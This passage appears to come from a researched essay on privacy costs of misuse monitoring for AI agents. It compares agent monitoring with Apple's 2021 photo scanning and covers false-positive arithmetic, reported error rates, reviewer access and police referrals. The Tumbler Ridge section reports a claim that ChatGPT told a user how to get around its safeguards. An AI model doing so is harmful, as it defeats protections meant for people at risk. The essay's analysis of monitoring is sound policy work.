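| Property | Apple's 2021 plan | Misuse monitoring of an agent |
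|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | On the phone, before upload | On servers where the model already processes the text |
| Who chose the system | Apple, for users of iCloud Photos | The user, but not the user's correspondents |
| What it looks for | Copies of known abuse pictures | Whatever the provider's rules count as misuse |
| Whose data it covers | The owner's photos | The user's requests, plus mail and files that are often other people's |
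| Who can change the target | Child-safety organizations under two governments, through Apple | The provider |
| Who would notice a change | Anyone comparing the list's published number | The provider's staff |
| How to refuse | Turn off iCloud Photos | Users can disconnect the account; correspondents can only stop writing |

### The case that they differ

Apple's scanner would have searched photos that their owner had not asked anyone to examine, and it would have done so before they left the phone. Martin asked his agent to read his email, and the model needs the readable text to do that. If the provider runs a classifier on the same servers, it is using text it already has for a second purpose.

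Customers have also agreed to some checking. Abelson and colleagues note that companies that scan on their own servers accept only certain kinds of material, and that people consent to this when they sign up. AI providers' terms work in much the same way, whatever legal weight that consent carries.

A better argument than consent is that providers are responsible for what their own systems do. If the bank fraudster writes his letter himself and keeps it on an iPhone, Apple has no part in the fraud. If his agent writes the letter and emails it to forty pensioners, the provider's model wrote it and the provider's computers sent it. Most people would expect an agency that supplies human assistants to stop one from posting forged bank letters, and they wouldn't call this spying on the client. But they might object if the agency also kept copies of the client's mail that the assistant had opened.

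Refusing is fairly easy for the user. An iPhone owner could have avoided Apple's check by giving up iCloud Photos. Martin can avoid his provider's by filing the insurance claim himself, and his email will still work. Refusing will become harder if employers and insurers start to assume that everyone has an agent.

Abelson and colleagues count a system as a client if people intend it to be a private space, "regardless of the underlying technology". They include home file servers and encrypted messengers, and leave cloud drives in a gray area. By that test, a misuse scanner inside a Muse user's private virtual machine would arguably count as client-side scanning, even though the machine is in Meta's data center.

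The user's choice is also less informed than it sounds. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025, Tiwari and Whittaker, two leaders of the messaging service Signal, argued that the way agents work conflicts with consent. According to Learning Library's transcript, *Velvet Glove Coup*, their example was an agent booking a trip from Paris to Berlin. It might make hundreds of requests to a bank, an airline and a calendar, and if it stopped to ask about each one, it would hardly be an agent. The user therefore agrees to a goal without knowing what the agent will open to reach it.

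Privacy International makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which told users of its earlier agent that they were "always in control" but left them to decide what information to risk. Martin can decide that for a request he is typing, but not for each message in a mailbox that goes back fifteen years.

### Why telling a brother isn't telling a safety team

Even if Martin had read every message before connecting his mailbox, Ruth had not agreed to anything. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people share it, helps explain why that matters. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the kind of information and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider give the example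 of wiretaps, where police may receive a suspect's conversations on the condition that they have a warrant.

Ruth wrote to her brother about her diagnosis in confidence and asked him not to tell their mother. If a classifier flags the letter and a reviewer opens it, a stranger reads it because software gave it a high score. Ruth did not agree to that reader or to that condition for sharing the letter. Strict access rules at the provider would only reduce the number of strangers who see it.

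The insurer is also a stranger, but Ruth would probably accept that it needs the date of her operation to refund the holiday. She might well object to it receiving the line about her depression, which has nothing to do with the claim. Contextual integrity therefore lets us distinguish between two recipients, and even between two lines of one letter, which a simple division into public and private doesn't.

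A flow that breaks the norms is only presumed to be wrong. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider describe a second stage, in which one considers the interests of the people affected, the moral and political values involved, and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. A filter that stops a hidden instruction from forwarding Ruth's letter should be easy to justify, since it protects the confidence in which she wrote. A check on whether Martin is cheating his insurer doesn't serve the purposes of a conversation between brother and sister, so its defenders have to show that it benefits other people enough to justify it. They may be able to show this for a serious crime, but it is much harder to justify keeping an innocent woman's medical history for two years because of a classifier's mistake.

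Nissenbaum acknowledges that her theory favors established norms, and people have had little time to develop norms for agents. They may come to accept misuse checks as they accepted spam filters, which also process messages written by other people. However, a spam filter serves the person who receives the mail and normally doesn't report anyone.

It might also matter that a classifier isn't a person. *What does privacy mean now*, a blog essay, quotes an example by the philosophers Eldon Soifer and David Elliott in which someone in the shower notices an observer at the window. It matters a great deal whether the observer is the neighbor or the neighbor's cat, because the cat's opinion has no effect on anyone's life. A classifier that scores Ruth's letter as harmless and keeps nothing is quite like the cat. But a misuse classifier is meant to alert a person if it detects something, and it will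 sometimes do so by mistake.

### Whittaker's argument about agents in the operating system

Martin and Ruth used ordinary email, which their mail companies could already read. An agent is more like a phone scanner when it reads messages that were sent with end-to-end encryption. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, has made the best-known argument about this risk.

Signal has to display decrypted messages, so it relies on the operating system not to interfere. Tiwari and Whittaker compare this separation between apps and the operating system to the blood-brain barrier, and say that agents built into operating systems break it. Their main example is Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and saves the text in a searchable database on the computer. The database can include decrypted Signal messages. After security researchers protested, Microsoft delayed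 Recall and made it optional.

*Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) applies the argument to Google's Gemini on Android and Apple's new Siri AI on iPhones. Both can scan the screen to answer questions or carry out tasks. The captured text becomes available to whatever local database or remote server the agent is using, and Signal can no longer protect it. This "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation". Ruth could choose Signal for its encryption and never use an agent, but an agent on Martin's phone could still read her letter.

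Whittaker has also called such access "a kind of a backdoor". According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she was responding to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. He had predicted that Microsoft's Copilot could do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to find out who wanted what. Whittaker listed what Copilot would need, including her credit card, her calendar, her home address and her Signal messages.

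Signal now prevents screenshots on iPhones running iOS 27 and blocks AI assistants that it detects trying to capture chats on Android. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomes the change on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, partly because it is on by default. It is only a partial fix, because anyone who wants to take screenshots can turn it off, which also exposes their contacts' messages, and because it doesn't stop an agent from reading files stored on the phone. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) explains that Mac users have to exclude Signal in Siri's settings themselves. Gemini's automatic screen reading worked only in English in late November, so the risk also depends on language for now.

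Whittaker says that other companies' agents, such as Muse, often get access to apps through a phone's accessibility settings, which exist to help people operate their apps. She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let developers block all agents from an app without making the app worse to use. She also wants proper documentation, because Signal's developers spent months investigating phones to find out what the agents were doing.

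Smalley (2026) reports in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* that Google and Microsoft declined to comment and Apple did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Whittaker says that Apple and Google are in talks with Signal and that she is cautiously optimistic.

The closest thing to a rebuttal is a year-old statement from Meta. *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) reports Meta's position that its AI features run only when users choose them, and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it. That is a fair defense of an assistant inside WhatsApp, but Meta made it before releasing Muse, and the person who chooses to use the AI may be the other person in the chat.

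Whittaker shows that an agent can bring an encrypted conversation within a provider's reach, but not that any provider checks captured Signal messages for misuse. Reading a user's screen to help them also differs from reporting them, which was the purpose of Apple's scanner. The cryptographer Matthew Green doubts that this difference offers much protection. In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), he argues that a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy differ mainly in their prompts. A company could have its agents report crimes to it and then pass the serious ones to the government, which he calls "more or less what Apple proposed to do in 2021".

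Green's comparison describes what a company could do, and he doesn't claim that Apple is doing it. A reader commented that his analysis misdescribed Siri, whose agents reportedly have no access to the public internet. If so, the agents would be less likely to leak secrets to a search engine, but Apple could still program them to send it reports.

### How easily a classifier can get a new target

Someone who wanted Apple's scanner to search for a protest poster would have had to obtain a copy and get its fingerprint onto the list on every iPhone. Apple would also have needed to send out new software to search messages for protest plans.

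A provider can use a large language model as a classifier by giving it a written rule, such as "flag conversations in which the user is planning fraud", and the text to check. If someone changes "fraud" to "fraud or a strike", the classifier can start looking for strike plans in the next message. Nobody needs to collect examples of strike plans first, and the model can recognize one worded in a new way. Providers may prefer smaller classifiers that learn from labeled examples, because they are faster and cheaper. Changing these takes more work, but a language model can write many of the examples.

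Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a change. Researchers could reverse-engineer Apple's fingerprinting software because it was on people's phones, but a classifier's instructions stay on the provider's servers. Employees would know about the new rule, and one might object or tell a journalist. Everyone else would have to infer it from its effects, such as a sudden rise in banned accounts among union organizers. If the provider had kept old conversations, it could apply the new rule to those too.

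The same flexibility is useful for safety. When criminals invent a new kind of fraud, the provider can start looking for it that day. Written instructions can also narrow a search, for instance by excluding news reports, fiction and threats the user received rather than sent.

A rule that takes a minute to write may not work well. The provider would have to test it on many examples to find out how often it flags innocent people, which takes time. The need for testing is some protection against a careless company, but little against a government that wants a list of possible strikers and doesn't mind if half the names are wrong.

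Changing what Apple's scanner looked for would have involved other organizations and left evidence on every phone. A provider can rewrite a classifier's instructions without leaving evidence on users' devices, and without involving anyone else unless a law or contract requires it.

### Which objections carry over

The worry that someone could secretly change the monitoring target applies whether the provider checks instructions, retrieved content or actions. The strength of most other objections to phone scanning depends on which of these the provider checks.

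Checking a user's instructions is the easiest kind of monitoring to defend. Martin sends his request to the provider's system and wants the system to act on it, so the provider isn't searching something he had kept private from it. Most requests also reveal more about the user than about anyone else, though users sometimes paste in other people's messages.

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, objects even to this. In an interview covered in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026), he said that AI companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He said that people confide in a chatbot as if it were a friend, when they are in "a huge group chat". Marlinspike stands to gain from this argument because he runs Confer, a rival chatbot whose conversations he says only the user can read. But he is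 right that people tell chatbots things they would not tell a company. That is a good reason to limit who reads their requests and for how long, but it doesn't justify a provider carrying out a request without checking whether it is for help with a crime.

Almost every objection to phone scanning also applies to scanning the content an agent retrieves. The scan covers people who aren't suspected of anything and never accepted any terms. They can avoid it only by not writing to anyone who uses an agent, and they usually don't know who does. The objection about encryption applies fully to a Signal chat that an agent has read from the screen, but not to most email.

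Monitoring an agent that reads email makes it easier to frame someone than Apple's photo scanning would have. An attacker would have had to get dozens of false matches past Apple's checks to have an innocent iPhone owner reported, but anyone who knows Martin's email address can send him a message about a bomb. A classifier that ignores who wrote the message might then flag Martin.

The security objection to phone scanning applies differently to agents. A scanner would have added software that reads private files, but a personal agent already reads them, whether or not it is monitored for misuse. Monitoring adds to the danger mainly when the provider keeps copies for later review, because hackers could steal those copies too.

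Checking actions raises the fewest of these objections. Apple would have looked at what people possessed, whereas an action check covers what the provider's own system is about to do, often to someone outside the conversation. The forty pensioners have a strong interest in that check but cannot carry it out themselves.

Marlinspike proposes monitoring AI models instead of their users. Companies would train narrow models that each detect one kind of bad behavior, and use them to check the general models. This could catch an agent that deletes files without being asked. But an agent that follows a fraudster's instructions may show no bad tendency of its own, particularly if the fraudster has split the work into innocent-looking pieces. The provider would still need to check how the agent's actions affect other people.

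It can often do so without the text, but if the check includes an attachment, the provider is again examining retrieved content. Ruth's letter is just as private when Martin's agent uploads it as it was in his mailbox.

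## What does monitoring cost people who have done nothing wrong?

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier flags far more innocent people than guilty ones. Most of the innocent people never find out, because a reviewer looks at their data and closes the case. A few lose their accounts. Others may become more careful about what they read and write, even if no classifier ever flags them.

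### Why most flags can be wrong

In an invented example, a provider has 10 million users and one in 10,000 misuses the agent. That makes 1,000 guilty users and 9,999,000 innocent ones. A classifier catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent. It flags 900 guilty users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the users it flags are guilty.

In general, if a share p of users misuse the agent, and the classifier flags a share s of them and a share f of innocent users, then the share of flags that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, lowering f raises this share much more than raising s does. In the example, catching every user who misuses the agent would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%, but cutting f from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

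Providers can also add a second check for everyone the classifier flags. Suppose it confirms the flags on 90% of the guilty users and 1% of the innocent ones. That leaves 810 guilty users and about 100 innocent ones, so about 89% of the remaining flags are right. But 190 of the 1,000 guilty users now escape, up from 100.

| Checks | Guilty users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Flags that are right |
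|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Second check makes unrelated mistakes | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Second check repeats half the classifier's mistakes | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Second check repeats all of them | 810 | 9,999 | 7% |

The improvement to 89% depends on the two checks making different mistakes. The innocent people who reach the second check are unusual, because something about them already looked guilty to the classifier. Such people may include a nurse who asks about fatal doses, a crime novelist, and a bank employee who tests whether customers fall for fraud. A second model that reads the same words may well be wrong about the same people, even if it is wrong about only 1% of the public.

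Running the classifier repeatedly also adds errors. If it ran every month and its mistakes were unrelated from month to month, it would flag about 119,000 innocent users in a year.

A low share of correct flags can be acceptable if a flag has mild consequences. For example, 10,000 false flags among 10 million users are a small nuisance if each one only makes the agent ask the user to confirm an action. They are serious if each one lets a stranger open the user's mailbox or causes its contents to be kept for two years, and they then also affect everyone who wrote to those users.

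### What the published error rates count

The best public figures on searches of private messages come from Europe's temporary exemption for child abuse scanning. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) compiles the figures five companies reported for 2023 and 2024. Abuse material can be rare among the items scanned. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material, or roughly one in 370,000. LinkedIn processed more than 24 million images and a million videos from the EU that year and found two illegal images.

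The error rates in the table look comparable, but each one measures something different.

| Who reported it | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta, 2024 | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items Meta acted on, then restored after an appeal |
| Yubo, 2024 | 13% | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action |
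| German federal police, 2024 | 48% (99,375 of 205,728) | Reports from the United States that were not criminally relevant in Germany |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals of ordinary traffic after adding classifiers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 0.05% | Ordinary traffic that newer classifiers refused |

Google's 0.54% is the share of flags that were wrong. The 0.1% in the invented example is the share of innocent people the classifier flagged, and 92% of its flags were wrong. A company can therefore quote a tiny error rate without revealing whether most of the people it flags are innocent.

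Google also calculates its figure as if its reviewers were always right. Meta counts a mistake only if the user appealed and won. In 2024 users appealed about 5% of the items Meta had acted on. Many of the users who didn't appeal were presumably guilty and had nothing to gain from it, but some may have been too ashamed or frightened to try. Microsoft had too little data to calculate a rate.

The figures for Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, are the closest comparison to misuse monitoring, because they cover grooming and new images, which no list of fingerprints can detect. If its moderators judged the cases correctly, Yubo wrongly suspected someone in 20% of the cases it flagged in 2023 and 13% a year later.

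The companies gave the Commission combined figures instead of a rate for each technology, and they did not use its standard form. The figures still show that hash matching is much more reliable than looking for new material, so the campaigner Patrick Breyer goes too far when he calls the companies' reporting "a total failure in data collection" in *Chat control evaluation report*. But the figures can't show how often scanning harms an innocent person.

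The German figure is nearly a hundred times Google's, and both may be correct. In 2024 the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for companies' reports. The interior ministry, the police and the government's commissioner on child abuse classed 106,353 of these as criminally relevant under German law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375 weren't all software errors, because a picture can break a company's rules or American law without being a crime in Germany. NCMEC's reports also cover public posts as well as private messages.

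The share had barely changed by mid-2026. According to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day, about half of them irrelevant to criminal law. Its president said the 2024 reports eventually led it to forward about 16,000 cases to the German states (heise online, *Sexual abuse*). That number isn't a count of correct reports, since one case may combine several and the police can't identify every suspect. BKA staff had to look at a great deal of private material to find those cases.

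Human review doesn't always happen, either. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, reports that the BKA accused a web hosting company of spreading child abuse material because of two legal YouTube videos. Officers had evidently not looked at the content, and the BKA admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked.

AI providers publish more about requests than about people. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters that block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cut the refusal rate to 0.05% by using two stages. A classifier that needs little computing power screens everything, and one that needs more examines only what looks suspicious. This is the same structure as the invented second check,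 although Anthropic also adopted it to save computing power.

Mistaken refusals can add up for a busy user, even at a low rate per request. If an agent made 2,000 requests a year and each had a 0.05% chance of a mistaken refusal, the user would get one a year on average. A refusal is annoying but brief, and refusal rates don't measure how often Anthropic wrongly investigates or bans anyone. The company publishes counts of banned accounts and successful appeals, but these have the same weakness as Meta's.

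A classifier can have a very low error rate even when every flag it raises is wrong. In Anthropic's later search of its contractors' conversations, all 62 flags in about 133 million exchanges were mistakes. That is only one mistake in about two million exchanges, but there may have been no real misuse for the classifier to find.

### The photograph taken for a doctor

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) is the best-known account of a false accusation by an automated scan. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the paper calls Mark, saw that his son's genitals were swollen and took photos. His wife booked an emergency video consultation because the pandemic had made office visits difficult, and a nurse asked for pictures in advance. According to Gizmodo, Mark's wife texted the photos from his phone to hers and uploaded them to the medical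 provider's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

Mark's phone had also copied the photos to Google's cloud. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. He appealed and explained what had happened, but Google refused to restore the account.

Mark lost his Google phone plan and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including pictures of his son's first years. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that the police investigation lasted nearly ten months. The detective concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark, because his phone number and email address no longer worked.

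Mark sent Google the police finding, but it still refused to reinstate him. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says Google's employees looked through his whole collection of photos of family and friends, as well as the picture the software had flagged. They found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman and counted it against him. Mark thought the video probably showed a private family moment. Google did the same to a father in Houston who had taken photos for a doctor, and the police there cleared him too.

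The photos were new, so hash matching would have missed them. A classifier flagged them, and a person at Google then confirmed the flag. Adding human review should raise the share of correct flags to 89%, but it failed here because the reviewer, like the classifier, had no information that a nurse had asked for the photos. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, which suggests that they considered a medical explanation and rejected it based on the photos alone.

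Mark's case would count as a correct detection under the methods that Google and Meta later used for the Commission, because a reviewer had confirmed the flag and Mark's appeal had failed. The published rates therefore leave out mistakes like this one, which harm people most.

The two fathers' cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are. In the EU, Google restored 10 accounts after 297 appeals in 2023 and 19 after 216 appeals in 2024. Most of the other appeals may have come from guilty users, but Google also rejected Mark's appeal, and he had done nothing wrong.

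The family's messages with the clinic contained the evidence that would have cleared Mark. A provider whose agent has access to such messages could look for an innocent explanation before closing an account, and Mark would probably have been grateful. But the reviewer would also read other private material while searching, including other people's medical letters. A better remedy would be to let accused users choose which messages to show, and to have someone who did not make the original decision decide the appeal. Mark offered Google his evidence, but nobody who was willing to change the decision looked at it.

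### Why a mailbox is harder to judge than a prompt

Companies usually test misuse classifiers on what people type to a model. A mailbox is much harder to classify because it contains so many messages, most of them written by other people, and some of the worst are there because the owner is a victim.

Even a classifier that is rarely wrong will flag some innocent people if it checks enough messages. In another invented example, a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. An innocent person with 20,000 messages then has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the agent opens them all. A provider could ignore anyone with only a few flags, as Apple planned with its threshold of 30 pictures. That works for pictures because one accidental match doesn't make another much more likely. But suspicious messages arrive in clusters, so a threshold would pick out the people who receive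 the most abuse.

Spam is the most common example. Almost everyone gets messages that impersonate a bank, offer stolen goods or promise a share of an inheritance. A phishing email in Martin's junk folder can have exactly the same text as the one the fraudster's agent sends to the forty pensioners. The classifier can't identify the criminal from the text alone, so it also needs data on who sent the email.

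Checking the sender solves most of this problem, but it works less well for victims who act on what they receive. Suppose a woman has two years of threats from a former partner and asks her agent to put them in date order for her lawyer. The agent retrieves hundreds of threats, copies them into a document and sends it from her account. A classifier that scores the text will detect threats in both the retrieved content and the agent's action. Her instruction explains why the agent sent them, but if a later review searches stored outputs without the instructions, she may appear to be the person making the threats.

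If she loses her account, she may also lose the evidence. The same is true of a parent who keeps the messages an adult sent to a child, or an employee who saves a manager's demands to falsify financial records. They need to keep this material because it is evidence of wrongdoing, which is also why a classifier flags it as suspicious.

Lawyers and journalists hold material that can look like evidence of wrongdoing as part of their work. A defense lawyer's mailbox may contain a client's confession, instructions for a fraud and photos of a crime scene. A journalist who covers extremism may correspond politely with extremists for months and ask them how they raise money. A false positive harms these users as soon as a person opens the file. Even a reviewer who correctly decides that the journalist has done nothing wrong may learn the name of a confidential source.

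A provider could exempt lawyers' and journalists' accounts, but criminals would then claim to be one or the other, and many people who do journalism have no employer to vouch for them. An exemption would also not protect the client or source whose message is in someone else's mailbox.

A modern language model used as a classifier can often tell a victim from an abuser easily if it has the whole conversation. But a provider that has measured its classifier only on prompts doesn't know how well it works on mailboxes. To find out, the provider would have to test the classifier on realistic mail from victims, lawyers and reporters. Companies have published no such results for personal agents.

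### What reviewers have seen

Four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI told Business Insider in 2025 that users talked to it as they would to a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies and explicit photos. The contractors said they also saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They found unredacted personal data more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other technology companies, according to *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025).

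The four contractors worked through two outside firms, Alignerr and Outlier, to improve the AI, not to investigate misuse. Four people are too few to show how much of the traffic was that personal. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle personal information. It also confirmed that some personalization projects let contractors see certain personal data, so some of this access was intended.

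Workers reviewing recordings from earlier voice assistants heard people who had not meant to use them. In 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive Siri recordings, and Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon workers around the world listened to clips from Alexa. Contractors for Microsoft heard children whose voices had set off an Xbox by accident. People who write to an agent's user are in a similar position to those children, since they did not decide to talk to the company that runs the agent.

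Misuse reviewers should see fewer conversations than people who rate answers for training, because they start from flagged conversations. But flagged material is more likely to be distressing or intimate, and reviewers have to read enough of it to understand it. Names are also harder to remove, since an investigator may need to know whether the same person appears in several accounts. In the invented example, reviewing every flag by hand would open the data of about 10,000 innocent users to reviewers. If each user had 200 correspondents, those mailboxes would hold messages from up to two million people. Reviewers would read only a fraction of those messages, but nobody outside the company could check which ones.

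### What people stop reading and writing

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something lawful because they fear someone is watching. It can harm people whom no classifier ever flags, but it is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people didn't do.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) began in June 2013. It tracked monthly views of 48 English-language articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles were chosen using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security watched for on social media. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before June 2013. They fell to about 2.2 million within two months, and the upward trend turned into a decline. Groups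 of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern.

This is good evidence that something changed in the summer of 2013, but weaker evidence of why. The Boston Marathon bombing that April probably sent many readers to articles on terrorism, and some of the later fall may be that interest fading. Views had also been as low as 2.2 million earlier in the period. Penney excluded an article on Hamas, whose traffic jumped with the fighting in Gaza, but he couldn't remove every effect of the news. Monthly totals can't show who stopped reading, or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

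Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), which tracked Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government, but only by a few percent, much less than on Wikipedia. This smaller figure is probably the better guide to the general size of the effect, because the study covered many more terms and had people rate how sensitive each one was.

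The writers' association PEN America surveyed about 520 American writers in October 2013. In its report, also called *Chilling Effects*, 24% said they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails, and 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular subject. The survey bears more directly on private mail than the other two studies do. But writers who cared about surveillance may have been more likely to answer, and people don't always describe their own behavior accurately.

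All three studies concern spying by a government that can imprison people, whereas the usual risk from a provider's misuse monitoring is losing an account. An AI safety check could therefore have a smaller effect. The effect could also be larger for some people, because an agent user hands over a whole mailbox and can lose years of work along with the account. No comparable study has measured what people stop writing because their friends use agents.

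Those friends usually don't know who has connected an agent, so the cautious choice is to leave sensitive things out of every message. Ruth could easily have told Martin about her diagnosis by phone. But someone who needs to send medical records to a relative abroad, or evidence of a crime to a reporter, may have no good substitute for writing.

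## When is a user reported to the police?

Most reports AI providers send to authorities concern child sexual abuse, and US law largely requires them. Reports of planned violence are much rarer. Each provider's staff decide whether to make them, and a wrong decision can leave people dead or put an innocent person in jail.

### Duties, choices and warrants

US federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require providers to look for such material, and a law that did would be subject to constitutional limits on searches done on the government's behalf. But a company that scans will find more of it, so better scanners lead to more mandatory reports. OpenAI says its reports may include the illegal content itself and information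 about both the user and the child.

A provider may also choose to disclose data in an emergency, either by contacting the police on its own initiative, which OpenAI calls a referral, or by answering an urgent police request without waiting for a warrant. OpenAI's policy allows this if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is needed to prevent it. Police who make an urgent request must explain why they don't have time to get a warrant. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

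Investigators can also demand data through legal process. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent from US authorities before it hands over content such as chats, while a subpoena can be enough for a name, an email address or payment details. It disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests it received in the second half of 2025. Anthropic received two such requests in that period, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both.

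The table gives the latest published counts, mostly from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and from Anthropic. They cover different periods.

| Route to the authorities | Who starts it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of child sexual abuse | Provider, by law | 126,597 (January–June 2026) | 15,079 (January–June 2026) |
| Referrals about violence | Provider, by choice | Over 200 (July–September 2026) | No count in its transparency reports |
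| Emergency requests | Police | 28 (January–June 2026) | 0 (July–December 2025) |
| Legal demands for content | Police or other agencies | 146 (January–June 2026) | 2 (July–December 2025) |
| Legal demands for account details | Police or other agencies | 620 (January–June 2026) | 20 (July–December 2025) |

OpenAI may send several reports about one user or picture, so its child abuse reports far outnumber the people reported. At Anthropic, hash matching produced 84% of the reports. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new abuse images, the kind of tool that flagged the photos Mark took for his son's doctor.

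Legal requests to OpenAI for user content nearly doubled from one half-year to the next, and requests for account details almost tripled. These figures exclude the referrals that OpenAI starts itself, which far outnumber the emergency requests it receives from police. In a post on October 30, the company disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the post didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't promised to include those details.

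### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to Canadian police. Five of the dead were pupils. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

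OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. After an automated system flagged the account, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation, and the company closed the account. But they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral.

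After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

The letter doesn't describe what she had written. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were her conversations with ChatGPT, though *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist found the chatbot had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If that is right, OpenAI's failure began well before anyone had to decide whether to refer her to the police, and a lower threshold for referral would not have fixed it.

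Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the attack. They called the meeting disappointing and threatened to regulate chatbots if companies could not show that they had safeguards. They also asked OpenAI to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and it agreed. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return, regular checks of the score that triggers an automated flag, and further work with the government on the criteria for referrals. OpenAI could change these promises without asking Canada's Parliament.

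*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced a lawsuit in California in September and said OpenAI would not give the province the chats. OpenAI's policy on government requests is meant for police and other agencies with legal process, not for opponents in a lawsuit. Still, the refusal leaves the public relying on an anonymous leak to judge what OpenAI's reviewers saw.

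### The thresholds now

OpenAI had changed its criteria by the time O'Leary wrote. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time. The change from "planning" to "risk" matters most because someone may be dangerous without discussing a plan with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today.

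Before a referral, OpenAI's reviewers send a small share of flagged cases for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult cases.

Anthropic's rule against disclosing customers' information has an exception for emergencies that may cause "imminent physical harm or death", but the company doesn't say when it will call the police. Google's and Meta's general policies on government requests similarly permit disclosure to prevent death or serious injury. These policies give the companies a great deal of freedom. If an Anthropic user writes about killing someone, neither he nor his intended victim can tell from the published wording whether a reviewer would report him.

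OpenAI has also added measures that fall short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Pausing the account of a harmless user, such as a novelist, does less damage than a police visit, but a dangerous user can carry on elsewhere, so a pause protects others less than a referral does.

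### Missing a killer, reporting an innocent man

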